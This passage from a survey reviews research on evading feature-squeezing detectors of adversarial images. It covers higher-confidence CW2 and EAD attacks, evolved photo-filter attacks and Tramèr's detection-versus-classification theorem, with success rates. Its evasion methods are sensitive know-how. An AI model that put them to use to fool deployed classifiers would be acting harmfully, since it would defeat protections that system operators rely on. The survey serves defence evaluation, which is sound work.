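The same problem can affect a filter combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing how many levels it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original evaluation, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept 80% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack it kept 30%, while an adversarially trained network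 without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned less from them.

Xu and colleagues combined 1-bit rounding with adversarial training on MNIST by adding the rounding after the network was trained, so it could not weaken the training in this way.

### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

An attacker may not need to know the squeezers. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) left the detector out of the search for adversarial examples and only made the attacks stronger. They used the same pretrained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and sampled 100 test images from each dataset.

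The Carlini and Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, which controls how far the wrong label must lead in the classifier's raw scores, the numbers that the last layer converts into probabilities. Xu and colleagues set κ to 10. Sharma and Chen raised it for CW2, and the table gives the percentage of their images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, with the average L2 size of the perturbation in brackets.

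| Dataset | κ | Any wrong label | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 (1.96) | 0 (2.75) | 0 (3.21) |
| MNIST | 20 | 15 (2.47) | 10 (3.42) | 24 (3.98) |
| MNIST | 30 | 64 (3.02) | 67 (3.97) | 91 (4.81) |
| MNIST | 40 | 87 (3.59) | 97 (4.94) | 100 (5.72) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 (0.27) | 0 (0.37) | 0 (0.45) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78 (0.71) | 51 (0.90) | 6 (1.01) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96 (1.42) | 98 (1.95) | 94 (2.13) |
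| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100 (2.83) | 100 (4.71) | 100 (4.96) |

The detector compares probabilities, and these barely change once one class is far ahead. If the wrong label leads by 50 in the raw scores and squeezing removes 30 of that, it still leads by 20. Every other class then has a probability of at most about two in a billion, so the distance between the two predictions is practically zero. If only one rival class matters, even a remaining lead of 7 gives a distance of about 0.0018, which is below the strict MNIST threshold of 0.0029.

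Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, a variant of CW2 that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. At κ = 20 on MNIST, 80% of EAD's untargeted images got past the defence, compared with 15% of CW2's. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.92 for EAD and 0.67 for CW2, which probably helped EAD push pixels across the 1-bit cutoff. CW2 did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at κ = 50, although Sharma and Chen write that EAD did better in all cases.

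The EAD result is hard to reconcile with the reply to He and colleagues. Without taking the detector into account, EAD succeeded on 80% of the digits with an average L2 perturbation of 2.77, while the adaptive attack in the reply succeeded on 68% with 2.80. When the target was the least likely class, EAD succeeded on 78% and the adaptive attack on 24%, although EAD used a smaller perturbation. The samples differ, but gaps this wide support the view that the adaptive attack searched badly.

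The CW2 and EAD attacks didn't limit the change to any single pixel, so the objection about visible changes applies to them too. Sharma and Chen call the distortion minimal, based on sample pictures. They also tested BIM (which they call I-FGSM), which does limit the change per pixel. On CIFAR-10, every image from the untargeted BIM attack got past the detector with changes of at most 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255. Aldahdooh and colleagues later found similarly that feature squeezing detected almost none of the BIM and PGD images with changes of up to 16 steps. In Sharma and Chen's MNIST tests, BIM needed changes of up to 0.9, which clearly distorted the digits.

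### Photo filters chosen by evolution

Attackers can also avoid the kinds of change squeezers remove. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021), Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni imitated five Instagram filters, which alter contrast, brightness and saturation. They looked for a single sequence of filters that would fool the classifier on as many pictures as possible.

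The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which mixes and mutates a population of candidate sequences and keeps the best. It scored each sequence by how many labels the sequence changed and how many of the altered pictures a feature squeezing detector flagged. The algorithm needs only the outputs of the classifier and the detector, so hiding the gradient does not hinder it. The researchers used 200 CIFAR-10 test images to select the sequences, then tested them on the other 9,800.

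Three versions of the algorithm changed the label of 56.3%, 63.7% and 63.8% of these images. The detector, with the squeezers that Xu and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, flagged 4.5%, 3.5% and 3.4% of the altered images that changed the label. These rates are similar to the 4.93% of unaltered images that the 2018 detector flagged, although that detector used a different classifier and threshold.

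Squeezing probably failed because a colour filter changes large areas in the same way, so the classifier sees almost the same altered colours in the attacked image and in every squeezed copy. The changes are visible and far exceed the usual distance limits, so the attack relies on people being used to filtered photographs. The target was also a small, older network, and part of the attack's success may reflect how badly that network handles unusual colours in general.

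### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that works against every perturbation up to a size ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label for every perturbation up to ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than labelling altered images correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

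The classifier passes the image to the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns its label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector accepts an original image with the right label, and an attacker then changes that image by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one accepted image, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any other accepted image it finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the original. By assumption, the detector never accepts a wrong label at that distance, so the label is right. The same reasoning shows that a code able to detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

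The search would take far too long to run in practice. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because the amount of training data, rather than computing time, seems to limit how robust classifiers are, and nobody knows how to make them more robust by using unlimited computation when classifying. A claim to detect all attacks up to ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify correctly up to ε/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, mostly because the evaluations had used only fixed attacks and not adaptive ones.

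Feature squeezing is one of the detectors he examined. For ImageNet and L2 attacks of size 1.0, he derives a robust accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier at size 0.5. The 67% is hard to reproduce. His formula subtracts the classifier's error, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. With the 2018 top-1 error of 31.64% and false positive rate of 8.33%, the result is about 60% even if the detector misses no attacks, and 46% with the overall share of missed attacks. He may have used top-5 accuracy, which would make the comparison with a top-1 figure unfair. The formula can also subtract the same image twice, so the true robust accuracy could be higher than the calculated value.

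Xu and colleagues did not claim to stop every attack of a given size, and they wrote that robustness against adaptive attackers needed further study. Tramèr's theorem allows for a robust detector but makes it unlikely that a few simple filters could provide one, because they would then also provide the solution to a problem that much more elaborate methods have not solved. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier provably keeps 39% accuracy against changes of 4 steps out of 255, and one detector keeps 37% against changes of 8.

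### The position in 2025 and 2026

Athalye and colleagues asked that a defence come with a testable claim, such as a certain accuracy at a stated distance against an attacker who knows everything except the random choices. None of the studies described here provides such a figure for feature squeezing on colour images. Measuring it would require an attack that includes all three squeezers in its search and stays within a fixed distance limit from the start.

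The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its current classification of attacks and mitigations, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025 and issued a corrected version that April. Being listed there does not show that a defence works. Experiments from 2026 give little support for fixed filters, since both the retina filter and strong JPEG compression protected the classifier less once the attack took them into account.
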